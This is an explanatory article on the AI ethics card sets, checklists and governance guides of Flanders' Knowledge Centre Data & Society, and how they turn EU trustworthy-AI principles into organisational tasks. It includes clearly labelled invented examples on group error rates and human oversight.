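# The AI ethics toolkits and card sets of Flanders' Knowledge Centre Data & Society

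## What is the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, and why does it make ethics tools?

The Knowledge Centre Data & Society (in Dutch, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) is a publicly funded centre in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. Three university research groups run the centre, which works on the legal, ethical and social questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises. Besides publishing research and advising policymakers, it has since 2020 offered free tools, such as card sets, checklists and guides, for organisations that build, buy or use AI systems. Many of these tools turn European ethics guidelines, and more recently European law, into questions and steps.

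### Origin, funding and mandate

In 2019, the Flemish government approved a policy plan for AI and created the centre under it. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists the centre's three partners in its entry *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025): imec-SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), imec-MICT at Ghent University, and the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven. The first two study media, technology and the people who use them, and the third is a law group. None of them is a computer science department, which probably helps explain why so many of the centre's tools are meant for reading and discussion and so few are software. Computable, an IT trade publication, reported at the launch that the centre would be based on the VUB campus and would share its knowledge with companies, politicians and citizens.

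The Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation pays for the centre. How much it pays is harder to establish. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the whole AI plan for the department, and its team, van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues (2023), in *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie*, set out the budget for 2019 to 2023. Research received about €12 million a year and the promotion of AI in business about €15 million. A third strand, for public awareness, training and guidance, had about €5 million a year, and the centre shared that sum with three other activities:

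- the Flemish AI Academy (VAIA), which trains researchers and professionals;
- amai!, a programme of science communication and citizen science about AI;
- work on digital skills by VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and enterprise.

The third strand thus received roughly a sixth of the plan's yearly money, and the centre received only part of that. Neither the OECD nor the summary by van der Graaf and colleagues gives a separate figure for the centre.

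The OECD entry, dated July 2025, lists the centre as active and names the same department as its funder. No source gives the current budget. Some of the centre's work has other funders. In 2026 it worked with UNESCO and the government's AI expertise centre to help the Flemish administration form a common view of how to govern its own use of AI. In its blog post about the project, *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* ("Give your AI principles a backbone", October 2026), the centre credits the funding to the Technical Support Instrument, a European Union programme that helps member states with reforms.

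The centre's mandate is broad and has changed little. On its technology transfer site, VUB described the aim as "socially responsible, ethical and legally appropriate implementations of AI in Flanders". CPDP's *Sultan Erdogan*, a speaker profile from a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, lists the centre's work as publishing guidance, developing tools and workshops, following legislation at Flemish, Belgian and European level, and tracking public attitudes to AI, with priorities set in an annual plan. In a 2026 job advertisement, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Vacature jobstudent*, the centre first describes its target groups as business and policymakers, then adds civil society and citizens a few lines later. The narrower description fits the tools better, since nearly all of them assume an organisation with staff, projects and someone in charge.

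The OECD classes the centre as a non-binding initiative. The centre is not a regulator, and a company that ignores its card sets breaks no rule, so the tools can only have influence if people choose to use them.

### The European guidelines behind the tools

When the centre opened, the European Union had no law specifically on AI, only voluntary guidelines that were a few months old. The European Commission had set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 and asked it for ethical guidelines and policy recommendations. The 52-member group published a draft of the guidelines that December, received comments from more than five hundred respondents, and issued the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Flemish organisations could read the guidelines in Dutch as AI HLEG's *Ethische richtsnoeren voor betrouwbare KI* (2019).

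The expert group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with the legislation that applies to it, and ethical AI respects ethical principles and values. Robust AI is technically and socially sound, a condition the group added because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. AI must meet all three conditions to be trustworthy. The group's guidelines cover only ethics and robustness, so an organisation that follows them still has to check separately whether it complies with the law.

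The text moves from the abstract to the concrete in three stages. At the top stand four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out what a system does and why. The group acknowledged that these can conflict. From the principles it derived seven requirements for AI systems:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions about a system that affects them, and someone is able to step in and overrule it.
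2. Technical robustness and safety: the system works accurately and reliably, withstands attacks, and has a fallback for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, controls who has access to it, and looks after the quality of the data it uses.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and the organisation can trace and explain how the system reached a result.
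5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developers look for and remove unfair bias, make the system accessible, and involve the people it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers the effects on society, democracy and the environment, including those on people who never use the system.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the system, others can audit it, and people whom it harms have a way to obtain redress.

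The third stage was a checklist of questions under the same seven headings. The group told readers to adapt the list to their own system and never to treat it as complete. It also warned explicitly that trustworthy AI is not about ticking boxes. It said an organisation has to keep identifying requirements and evaluating solutions for as long as the system is in use, and has to involve stakeholders.

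That first checklist was a trial version. After organisations tested it, the expert group published a revision in July 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, usually called ALTAI. It is a self-assessment in which an organisation answers questions about its own system, and nobody outside the organisation checks the answers or issues a certificate.

### From a principle to a next step

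Even with a list of questions to guide it, a team can accept all seven requirements and still not know what to do next.

Suppose, for example, that a company wants its software to select job applicants for interview fairly. A hundred women and a hundred men apply, and forty of the women and sixty of the men are qualified. If the software selects exactly those hundred people, it makes no mistakes, but 60 per cent of the men get an interview and 40 per cent of the women do. If the company instead invites fifty of each, it turns away ten qualified men and invites ten unqualified women. Either policy could be called fair, so the company needs more than a commitment to fairness to choose between them. It also has to decide whether to ask first why fewer of the women counted as qualified, since the reason might be a biased definition of the job.

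Someone also needs the authority to choose the definition, and someone has to collect the figures, which may mean recording applicants' sex and so having to deal with the privacy requirement. The company needs to decide in advance whether, if the gap is large, it will change the software, stop using it, or report to the board and carry on. None of this is especially technical, but a development team with a deadline will not do it unprompted, and a small firm that has bought the software from a supplier may not realise that it has to answer these questions itself.

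The same gap appears in public administration. The Flemish government has adopted principles for its own use of AI, with eight conditions for trustworthiness, which are the expert group's seven requirements, slightly reworded, plus lawfulness. In its October 2026 post, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij approves of these principles, then asks which rules staff must follow, how anyone will notice if the principles are no longer followed, and what happens then. It answers that governance needs guidelines, procedures, named responsibilities, staff awareness, and monitoring. The centre was still putting these questions to its own government seven years after the guidelines came out, which suggests that agreement on principles was never the main obstacle.

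The centre calls this work "ethics in practice". *Willemien Laenens*, a staff profile at imec-SMIT, one of the partner groups, describes it as putting ethical reflection into practice while people design, develop and implement a system. A team can still change its data or its plan at the design stage, whereas problems found in a review after launch tend to be expensive to fix.

### Four kinds of tool

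"Ethics tool" is a loose term for at least four things, which differ in the work they require and in how much an outsider could verify afterwards.

A prompt card holds a question about a possible problem, and a team discusses whether that problem could arise in its own project. The centre has published two sets, the AI Blindspots cards and the later GenAI Blind Spots cards, which cover generative AI (AI that produces text and images). The first shares its name with an American deck, *AI Blindspot* (2019), which defined blind spots as "oversights in a team's workflow" that can cause unintended harm. The questions have no wrong answers, and people without technical training can join in, but the only record of the discussion is whatever notes somebody takes.

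A person using a checklist goes through fixed items and marks whether the organisation has dealt with each. One of the centre's brAInfood explainers, a series of short illustrated sheets, turns the seven requirements into such a checklist. A manager can file the marked list and compare it with last year's. The list is quick to complete, but people can complete it without thinking, which is the failure AI HLEG had in mind in its remark about boxes, so a completed list doesn't prove that anybody examined the system.

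A governance guide covers the whole organisation rather than a single AI system. The person who works through it needs some authority to assign tasks, because the questions are about who may approve a new AI system, who keeps track of the systems already in use, and who handles complaints. If the work succeeds, the organisation has roles and procedures that also apply to the next system it buys, and not just a policy document. ALLY, which the centre made with the Brussels institute FARI, is one such guide.

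An impact assessment is a structured, written examination of whom a particular system may affect, how, and what the organisation intends to do about it. The best-known example in Europe is the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. A Dutch example made for algorithms is the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, or FRAIA, which the Centre for Digital Humanities at Utrecht University includes among its tools. An impact assessment takes the most work of the four and normally involves people from several departments. But it leaves a written record, so an auditor or a person whom the system has wronged can read why the organisation thought a risk acceptable and dispute its reasons.

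The boundaries between these tools are not sharp. ALTAI is laid out as a checklist, but an organisation that answers it at length, with reasons, has written something close to an impact assessment. A team might also use a card to discover a problem and an assessment to decide what to do about it. Still, teams should not mistake a less thorough tool for a more thorough one, for instance by treating an afternoon with a card set as proof that somebody has assessed the system.

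### The tools and their dates

Several of the centre's recent tools are aids to complying with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, and fit none of the four kinds neatly. The Act's duties take effect in stages. Its transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the centre wrote a guide to them, *AI Act transparantievereisten*, for "providers", who supply AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. After the EU changed some of the Act's deadlines and duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, the centre published two more aids in the last week of August. *brAInfood - Tijdlijn AI Act* is a timeline, and *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen* is an information sheet on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to work with AI.

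The centre has continued its work on ethics tools alongside these. At the Flanders AI Forum in Mechelen on 20 October 2026, staff showed businesses the GenAI Blind Spots cards and a tool for gathering ideas about AI, according to Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*. The centre also teaches people to use such tools. It scheduled a three-day course for November 2026, aimed at professionals who share responsibility for how their organisation adopts AI, according to Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Twee opleidingen over verantwoorde AI in de praktijk in het najaar*.

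In the table, a dash stands where a date is missing.

| Tool | Date | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| AI Blindspots cards | 2020 | Teams working on an AI system |
| brAInfood checklist of the seven requirements | 2020 | Organisations that build or use AI |
| ALLY (with FARI) | – | Organisations planning how to govern their AI |
| GenAI Blind Spots cards | Announced by May 2026 | Teams in organisations that use generative AI |
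| AI Act transparency guide | 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
| brAInfood timeline of the AI Act | 26 August 2026 | Organisations with duties under the Act |
| Information sheet on the AI literacy duty | 29 August 2026 | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
| "Wat is jouw idee voor AI?" ("What is your idea for AI?") | Shown 20 October 2026 | Businesses that want to involve their employees |
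| The EU AI Act in 6 steps | – | People running an AI-related project |
| AI literacy checklist | – | Organisations planning staff training |
| AI literacy signpost | – | Organisations starting work on AI literacy |

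## How do the AI Blindspots cards work?

The method is easiest to follow in the American deck, *AI Blindspot*, because all its cards are published in full. Ania Calderon, Dan Taber, Hong Qu and Jeff Wen produced it in 2019 during Assembly, a programme of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society published its own AI Blindspots cards a year later.

A blind spot is something a team overlooks without meaning to. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Hong Qu* (2020), Qu gave an example from an early job at YouTube. The comments under videos were negative and snarky, so Qu and two colleagues let viewers vote comments up or down, expecting the constructive ones to rise. Instead, viewers voted up the most obnoxious comments and voted down people they disagreed with. The buttons worked as designed, but the team had assumed that people would use them kindly.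 Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing AI Blindspot* (2019) compares such oversights to the blind spots that every person has, which people can roughly locate but find hard to perceive. A team can't easily search for an assumption it doesn't know it holds, so the cards provide topics from outside the team.

### The nine topics

The makers of the American deck sorted its nine topics by the stage of a project at which a team should think about them.

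| Stage | Card | What a team might overlook | Case on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Purpose | Whether the technology suits the problem | Epidemiologists sought phone records to follow people's movements in the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone, but Ebola spreads by direct contact |
| Planning | Representative Data | Groups missing from the data | Software found 95% of melanomas and doctors 89%, but the software worked only on light skin |
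| Planning | Abusability | Ways in which hostile users could exploit the system | Foreigners bought political adverts on Facebook to influence elections |
| Planning | Privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal information | Others can use welfare applicants' data to deny them housing or jobs |
| Building | Discrimination by Proxy | Data that stand in for a trait such as sex | Amazon's hiring algorithm was biased against women |
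| Building | Explainability | High-stakes decisions that nobody can explain | A lender that cannot justify its credit scores may violate Americans' legal rights |
| Building | Optimization Criteria | Harm from the chosen measure of success | A hospital's cancer screening system aimed only at accuracy, which can mean false alarms or missed cancers |
| Deploying | Generalization Error | Differences between the training data and the real world | Facebook's filter missed shootings filmed with head-mounted cameras, because it had learned from third-person footage |
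| Deploying | Right to Contest | The need for a way to challenge a decision | A murder defendant challenged a DNA-matching algorithm, and the judge excluded the sample |

The cases vary in quality. The Facebook advertising case is among the best because it covers both the first mistake and a blind spot in the repair. Facebook began to verify the identity of people who bought political adverts, and the check then stopped nonpartisan news organisations from promoting their own articles about politics. The Privacy and Explainability cards, by contrast, describe possible harms without naming an incident. The Explainability case also depends on an American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so a Flemish team would need a different example.

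### What is on a card

Each card begins with a short summary of the blind spot. The "Have you considered?" section lists three to five actions, and the "Have you engaged with?" section lists three kinds of people to consult. Each card also has a case study and a QR code linking to further reading.

Six of the nine cards list "affected communities", the people about whom the system will make decisions, among those to consult. Others list lawyers, statisticians or social scientists. This step is easy to skip because the team has to arrange to talk to people outside the meeting.

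The deck also contains a joker card, which has the usual headings but no text under them. Calderon and colleagues included it for problems they had not thought of, and asked users to keep refining the deck. The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence lets anyone copy, translate, change or sell the cards, as long as they credit the makers and indicate what they changed.

The makers kept revising the deck themselves. A later web version at the MIT Media Lab has eleven topics. The new ones are Oversight, which recommends a diverse supervisory body with formal authority, and Consultation, which recommends public participation at every step. Both belong to a fourth stage, Monitoring. The first deck was for people who build AI systems, but technology companies proved hard to win over. By December 2020, Stanford HAI reported, Qu was redesigning the cards for activists and non-profit organisations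 that might have to oppose such systems. The redesign gave each of its eleven blind spots an icon and compared AI to a child that is learning and to a puppet in its makers' hands. Qu planned to try it with a community group in Detroit that opposed the police's use of facial recognition.

### One card in full: Discrimination by Proxy

The summary on the Discrimination by Proxy card explains how software can discriminate by sex or ethnicity even if nobody gives it that information, which many organisations believe is impossible. The software can learn from other facts about a person that may be correlated with the missing one. A postcode, for instance, can reveal a good deal about ethnicity in a segregated city.

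The case study is Amazon's internal hiring algorithm. Amazon did not give the algorithm gender as an input, but the text of a CV often reveals the applicant's gender, for example through membership of a "women's" team. The algorithm learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions, which were biased, and it reproduced that bias by marking down applicants whose CVs contained such words.

The card has four suggestions for the team:

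- consider how past practice in the field, such as employment or housing, might bias the data;
- do research with the people concerned and consult experts, to find out what that past practice was;
- identify and remove features that are correlated with vulnerable groups;
- develop a quantitative test of fairness for the different groups.

The card lists social scientists, human rights advocates and statisticians as people the team should consult. It leaves out affected communities, which is odd for a card about discrimination, although the suggestion about research partly makes up for this.

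Removing features is harder than the card suggests. If Amazon had deleted the word "women's", the algorithm might still have inferred gender from the name of a women's college or a sport that few men play. Almost everything on a CV correlates somewhat with gender, so a company that removed it all would have little left to judge. The quantitative test is more dependable because it shows whether women still do worse, whichever features are responsible. But the test requires a record of applicants' sex and a definition of fairness, as in the earlier example of job interviews, and the card doesn't provide a definition.

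### The centre's own deck

Far less is documented about the cards that the centre published in 2020. *RAI Guidelines* (2023), a paper on responsible AI guidelines for people in technical and non-technical jobs, lists the centre's "AI Blindspots Card Set 1.0" and "AI Blindspots Card Set 2.0" in its references, so the centre has issued at least two editions. Both entries link to English-language pages on the centre's website, so the centre also presented the cards to readers beyond Flanders.

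Those references give only titles. They do not show which topics the centre included, what it changed for the second edition, when in a project it intended teams to use the cards, whether it made versions for particular sectors, or how much it took from the American deck. The shared name makes some borrowing likely, and the licence allowed it. But the nine topics are an unreliable guide to the centre's cards, especially as the American makers were revising their own list in 2020.

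The centre's website also offers a form for assessing bias in data collection. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) includes the form in a list of more than fifty toolkits. Designers already used the centre's card format for ethics, and the list includes other card sets and games, such as the design firm IDEO's AI Ethics Cards and the Dutch design game Ethics Inc.

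### What happens in a session

The Oxford Internet Institute, announcing a talk by Calderon and Qu on *AI Blindspot* in October 2019, described the printed cards as "a provocation to stimulate discussion". So they need a group, and usually someone to lead it. For a session at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, the makers planned to split participants into groups and give each group cards. Facilitators would guide a discussion of how each blind spot might arise in a real case and how to guard against it. According to *AI Blindspot workshop at MozFest 2019* (2019), participants would also work through a simulated case about one machine-learning system. The makers also wanted feedback on the cards, including any gaps in the nine topics.

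FARI, the Brussels institute that made the ALLY guide with the centre, offers a 90-minute workshop called *FARI's AI Blindspots*. It is for professionals and leaders without a technical background who want to develop AI projects. Participants look for unconscious biases, social inequalities and other pitfalls at each stage of a project, from first idea to deployment, then discuss how to reduce the harm. FARI runs the workshop on request in Dutch, French or English, at the client's premises or its own, and gives non-profit and public bodies a 20 per cent discount. There is no exam, but participants can ask for a certificate of attendance.

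FARI describes the workshop as "grounded in MIT research". It probably means the American deck, because its summary of the content is close to that deck's wording, but it names neither the deck nor the centre. The workshop is therefore not good evidence of how the centre's own cards work.

Covering all nine topics in ninety minutes would allow ten minutes for each, with no time to explain the system under discussion or agree on what to do afterwards. A facilitator would do better to choose three or four cards that suit the project. However, this may leave out the topic that nobody had thought of, and finding that topic is the reason for using the cards. To reduce this risk, the group could read all the summaries quickly and then vote, or the facilitator could add a random card to the ones that seem relevant.

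The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of cards. Managers without technical training can say what a system is for and whom a mistake would hurt. They usually can't say what is in the training data or how the developers measured errors, so a session without a developer will produce a list of questions for one. Developers on their own usually know less about the system's purpose and whom a mistake would hurt.

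### An invented example: the benefit files

Suppose that a city wants software to sort applications for a benefit. The software sends each file either to quick approval or to a caseworker for a closer check. The city tries it on 1,000 old files that caseworkers have already sorted by hand, and counts an error wherever the software disagrees with them. Of the applicants, 900 belong to the city's ethnic majority and 100 to a minority. (The city and all the figures are invented.)

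| Files | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Minority | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

If the project team sees only the bottom row, it will correctly report that the software is right 93.5 per cent of the time, but it will miss that the software is four times as likely to get a minority applicant's file wrong as a majority applicant's. Minority applicants supplied a tenth of the files but account for almost a third of the errors. The overall error rate stays low because the other nine tenths of the files come from the majority.

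Several cards in *AI Blindspot* could lead the team to the middle row. Discrimination by Proxy does so most directly, because it suggests a quantitative test for different groups. Representative Data would lead the team to check how many minority files the software learned from. If those files were as scarce in the training data as in the trial, the software had little chance to learn what a normal file from that group looks like.

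The Optimization Criteria card covers a different risk, that the team may make things worse by trying to improve the score. Suppose the developers adjust the software so that the majority's error rate falls to 4 per cent and the minority's rises to 25 per cent. The software now makes 36 errors in the majority and 25 in the minority, or 61 in all. The overall error rate has improved from 6.5 to 6.1 per cent, but the minority is worse off. The card recommends watching several measures at once and gives the F1 score as an example, which combines the share of the software's selections that were correct with the share of deserving files that it selected. This is sensible advice, but an F1 score for all 1,000 files would also hide the gap between the groups, so the team has to calculate its measures for each group separately.

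The Generalization Error card concerns the years after launch and suggests, among other things, looking for shifts in demographics. If the minority's share of applications grew from 10 to 30 per cent and the software didn't change, the overall error rate would climb to 9.5 per cent. The city might then conclude that the software had deteriorated, even though it had failed the minority at the same rate from the start. The Right to Contest card deals with the people the software fails. A family whose file went to the wrong pile needs to know that software sorted it, on what grounds, and whom to ask for a correction.

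The city still has to do most of the work. It has to find out which applicants belong to the minority, although EU privacy law gives special protection to data about ethnic origin. It also has to check that the gap isn't due to chance. With 100 files, an observed error rate of 20 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 29 per cent, which is still well above 5 per cent, but four errors in 20 files would have been much weaker evidence. Finally, it has to separate the two kinds of error, because a needless check makes a family wait for its money, while a mistaken approval may lead the city to pay money it does not owe.

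The city also needs to know the cause, because the remedies differ. If the training data included few minority files, adding more might help. If applicants misunderstood a badly translated form, the city should rewrite it. More awkwardly, the caseworkers themselves may have treated minority applicants unfairly. In that case, some of the "correct" answers in the trial were wrong, and some of the software's 20 errors may not have been errors. The cards touch on this in their warnings about historical bias, but colleagues can't settle the question by discussing it, so someone has to reopen the files.

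The city then has to decide what to do. It could send every minority file to a caseworker, which would remove the software's errors for that group but make those applicants wait longer because of their ethnicity. It could also delay the launch or drop the software. The cards don't specify how large a gap is unacceptable or which official must decide.

### The GenAI Blind Spots cards

In the benefit example, the city can ask its developers for other training data or another measure of success. An office worker who asks a chatbot to draft a letter can't do this, because the company behind the chatbot chose the data and trained the model long before, without the employer's involvement. The centre's later deck, the GenAI Blind Spots cards, covers generative AI in organisations, which usually have no say in how the model is trained.

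Each card has a central question, a short explanation, a concrete example and some questions for reflection, according to VUB. The centre sorted the cards into four groups:

- how people build AI applications;
- how staff use them at work;
- what can follow from the text or images that the AI produces;
- how generative AI affects the organisation as a whole, and society.

Building a system is the subject of one of this deck's four groups of cards, while in the American deck it connected all nine topics. The centre developed the cards from workshops with experts, input from professionals who take part in AI training programmes, and the scientific literature on the ethics of generative AI. The deck is available in Dutch and English. Organisations can download it for free or buy a printed set for €10.

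One of its themes is shadow use, in which employees use AI tools outside their organisation's policies or without its knowledge. For example, an employee might paste a customer's complaint into a private chatbot account to get a quick summary, sending the customer's details outside the organisation without any manager's approval or knowledge. The American deck begins with planning, so it has no obvious place for AI use that was never planned as a project. Shadow use is a blind spot for management, and the employees who could point it out are the ones doing it. They are unlikely to do so in a workshop if they expect a reprimand, so the session leader should settle beforehand what will happen to anyone who speaks up.

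Other themes are data quality and the reliability of the AI's output. An organisation that didn't build the model can't inspect the training data, but it can test the output. It could, for instance, take fifty summaries that staff made with a chatbot, compare each with the original document, and count the omissions and invented details. It could also have the chatbot draft the same letter to customers with Flemish and Moroccan names and compare the tone. If the results are bad, the organisation can't retrain the model, but it can forbid the tool for certain tasks, require a person to check the text before it goes out, or switch suppliers.

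The team has to come up with such measures itself, as it did with the older deck, and perhaps more so. An American card lists actions and people to consult, but VUB's description of the GenAI cards mentions neither. Open questions suit a technology that one organisation may use for legal letters, job adverts and translations, since no short list of actions would fit all three. They also make it easier for a group to have an interesting discussion without deciding anything.

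## How do the tools turn European principles into tasks for an organisation?

The card sets start from possible mistakes, whereas the brAInfood checklist *How ethical is AI?*, published by Knowledge Centre Data & Society in 2020, starts from the principles. It puts the expert group's seven requirements on one page as 19 bulleted prompts, one for transparency and three for each of the others. Some prompts combine several questions, so there are 26 questions in all. The centre explains in a disclaimer that, because the requirements overlap, it cut redundant questions and kept the most pressing ones. It refers anyone who needs more detail to its AI Blindspots cards, which are meant for use at the start of a project or during development.

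### From requirement to prompt to evidence

*Responsible AI in Flemish Education* (2023) summarises what the guidelines put under each requirement, which helps show what the centre kept. The centre (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij) wrote the paper with Kenniscentrum Digisprong, the Flemish education department's centre for digital schooling.

Suppose a town wants a virtual assistant on its website to answer residents' questions and book appointments at the town hall. The city of Kortrijk has an assistant that answers questions day and night. The first three columns below follow the centre's two documents. The examples of evidence in the last column are not the centre's, because its checklist gives none.

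| Requirement | What the guidelines include | One of the prompts, shortened | Evidence the town would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Who can access users' data, and are there rules for access? | A list of everyone at the town and the supplier who can open the chats, the written rules, and a recent access log |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Accessibility, universal design, avoidance of unfair bias, participation | Does the system change access for marginalised groups, and is there an alternative for people it excludes? | Results of a trial with residents who read little Dutch or use a screen reader, and a staffed telephone line |
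| Accountability | Auditability, reducing and reporting harm, trade-offs, redress | Is there an overview of all decisions and trade-offs? | A dated record of what the town chose, what it rejected, who decided and why |

A project leader could answer all three prompts from memory in a minute, but collecting the evidence would take weeks. That work might reveal a problem, such as the supplier's support staff being able to read every chat. The prompt on marginalised groups is the most useful of the three because the remedy lies outside the software. Some residents will still need to speak to a person by telephone, however much the developers improve the assistant.

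The centre's shortened list leaves some things out. For example, none of its accountability prompts covers redress, although the guidelines do. The nearest substitute is a question under fairness about whether other people can point out bias, but reporting a problem does not in itself give a resident a remedy.

The single transparency prompt has the opposite fault, since it combines traceability, explanation and communication. The centre asks whether the team can show how the algorithm works to colleagues and to "anyone in contact with the system". But a technician who inherits the assistant needs documentation of the model and its data, while a resident needs to know that she is chatting with software and how to reach a person. A team that has met only one of these needs could easily answer yes.

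### Does a machine's decision rule out human oversight?

Under human agency and oversight, the centre asks who takes the final decision and adds, "If it is the machine, then there is no human oversight." The expert group's guidelines are more permissive. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal article, explains the three models in them:

- human-in-the-loop, where a person takes an active part in the process;
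- human-on-the-loop, where a person's role is limited to monitoring it;
- human-in-command, where people supervise the system at a high level and can decide when and how to use it.

A spam filter takes the final decision on every message, and nobody would want to approve its decisions one by one. If an IT employee reviews the rejected messages each week and can adjust the filter, the organisation has a human on the loop. Under the centre's rule, however, it has no oversight, because the filter takes the final decision. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the next prompt, about whether an autonomous or self-learning system has "mechanisms of oversight". That question would be pointless if a machine's decision always ruled out oversight.

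The rule can also be too lenient. A caseworker who had to confirm 200 of the software's recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have two and a quarter minutes for each, and after a few weeks she might simply confirm them all. The team would still pass, because a human takes the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that organisations and the people affected may wrongly assume that the human operator will catch every anomaly, and so rely on the system too much. The team would learn more by counting how often the caseworker overrules the software, or by planting a few known errors among the files and checking whether she finds them.

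The centre's line is still a reasonable default for decisions about benefits, jobs or loans. EU privacy law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and a team with no lawyer is safer being too strict here. But the centre should have limited the line to such decisions.

### The seven requirements and the nine cards

*AI Blindspot*, the American deck from 2019, has different gaps. It is not organised around the European requirements, so the matches in this table are approximate, and some cards fit more than one row.

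| Requirement | Closest cards in the American deck | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Generalization Error, Right to Contest | A card of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | Abusability, Generalization Error | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, Representative Data | Little |
| Transparency | Explainability, Purpose | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
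| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative Data, Discrimination by Proxy, Optimization Criteria | Accessibility for people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Purpose, Abusability | The environment |
| Accountability | Right to Contest | Independent audit |

A team could discuss all nine cards without asking how much electricity its system will use. The cards cover human oversight slightly better. The Generalization Error card suggests a human review process for outliers, but a system can also be wrong about ordinary cases. The later web version, MIT Media Lab's *A discovery process for spotting unconscious biases and structural inequalities*, still has no environmental card. Its Oversight card covers the supervision of organisations, not an employee's power to stop a machine.

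In other respects the deck is better than the checklist. The deck's Purpose card includes a suggestion to assess whether the tool suits the problem, while none of the checklist's 19 prompts is about whether the organisation needs AI at all. The deck also has a card on contesting decisions, so it covers some of the redress that the centre left out. The checklist, however, has a prompt on measuring and reducing the system's environmental impact over its whole life.

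No documentation shows whether the centre's own 2020 deck fills the gaps. An environmental card would fit in the GenAI Blind Spots deck's group on wider impact, but VUB's description of that deck mentions neither the environment nor human oversight.

### ALLY: from one system to the whole organisation

Many of the checklist's prompts only work if somebody is already in charge. For example, a town needs one employee to write the rules for access to residents' data and another to notice when colleagues ignore them. ALLY, the guide that the centre made with FARI, deals with these responsibilities. The two organisations launched it at a free lunchtime session in Brussels on 20 March 2025 (FARI, *ALLY Guide*, 2025).

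ALLY has four pillars, according to Maccarini, in *Navigate AI governance with confidence*:

- communication and participation: talking openly with the people involved and collecting their feedback;
- culture and skills: helping staff to be both positive and critical about AI, and to understand its technical and social sides;
- values and structures: setting the principles and frameworks that guide decisions;
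- processes and methods: working in a structured way that can be adapted to different projects.

These pillars don't match the seven requirements one to one. To make its assistant fair, the town may need all four: a channel for complaints, employees who can recognise bias, an agreed definition of fairness, and a test before each purchase.

The pillars contain "building blocks", which an organisation can browse on ALLY's website and combine into a strategy. Case studies describe how other organisations have applied them. The makers intended to add new blocks as research advanced and users ran into new problems. They also planned an online quick scan to point organisations to the blocks most relevant to them. Whether they completed it is not documented, and FARI (2025) did not mention it when announcing a demonstration of ALLY for that November. A quick scan would help beginners most, since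 they are the least able to tell which part of their governance is weakest.

In the workshop version, participants use the blocks to draw up a roadmap for their own organisation. The ALLY sessions at the launch and the November demonstration each lasted one hour, and the November session used a deck of ALLY cards. An hour is enough to learn what the blocks are, but hardly enough to agree on a strategy, especially if the person who controls the budget is absent.

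Neither Maccarini nor FARI describes an individual building block, so this example is invented. Suppose the town chooses a block on keeping a register of AI systems, under processes and methods, because nobody knows which AI tools its departments use. The choice becomes an action once the roadmap lists a person responsible and a date. For example, the data protection officer will ask every department for a list of its AI tools by 1 March. From April, the purchasing office will refuse to pay for any AI tool that is not in the register. In September, the officer will compare the register with the year's invoices to find any tools the departments forgot to list.

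Even then, the register would miss unofficial use of free chatbots, which produces no invoices, so the town would also need to work on the culture pillar.

### Help for towns and cities

The centre also gives local authorities more direct help. Vlaanderen's *Overzicht ondersteuningsaanbod* (2024), from a conference on local AI that January, shows how three organisations divided the work. The government's AI expertise centre offered an AI strategy and reusable software components. The VVSG, the association of Flemish cities and municipalities, represented its members' interests, collected examples of good practice and answered requests for advice, for instance about ChatGPT guidelines. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society supplied assessment tools, training, a learning network, a monitor of AI policy, and ethics guidance throughout a project. This guidance may be the most valuable of these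 services to a small town because an adviser, unlike a card set, can return after the first meeting and ask what happened. The overview does not show how many towns used it.

The VVSG and the centre have also run a learning track on responsible innovation since 26 March 2024, with support from VLAIO. The track lets municipal employees exchange experience, according to VVSG's *Artificiële intelligentie in het lokaal bestuur*, and its second meeting covered generative AI and chatbots. The two organisations also wrote a publication for local authorities that discusses projects in Flemish towns and gives tips for setting up a project. The VVSG refers its members to a webinar on the AI Act by the centre and the AI expertise centre.

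At the January conference the centre ran a 90-minute workshop with "Wat is jouw idee voor AI?", the card set it was still showing to businesses in 2026. Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Co-creatiesessie* (2024) sets out the timetable:

1. For 15 minutes, each table narrows down a local problem, such as slow permit applications, without thinking about AI yet.
2. For 25 minutes, participants go through 25 "what if" cards and write down ideas.
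3. For 15 minutes, they place the ideas on a grid according to how difficult and how novel they are, and choose the best.
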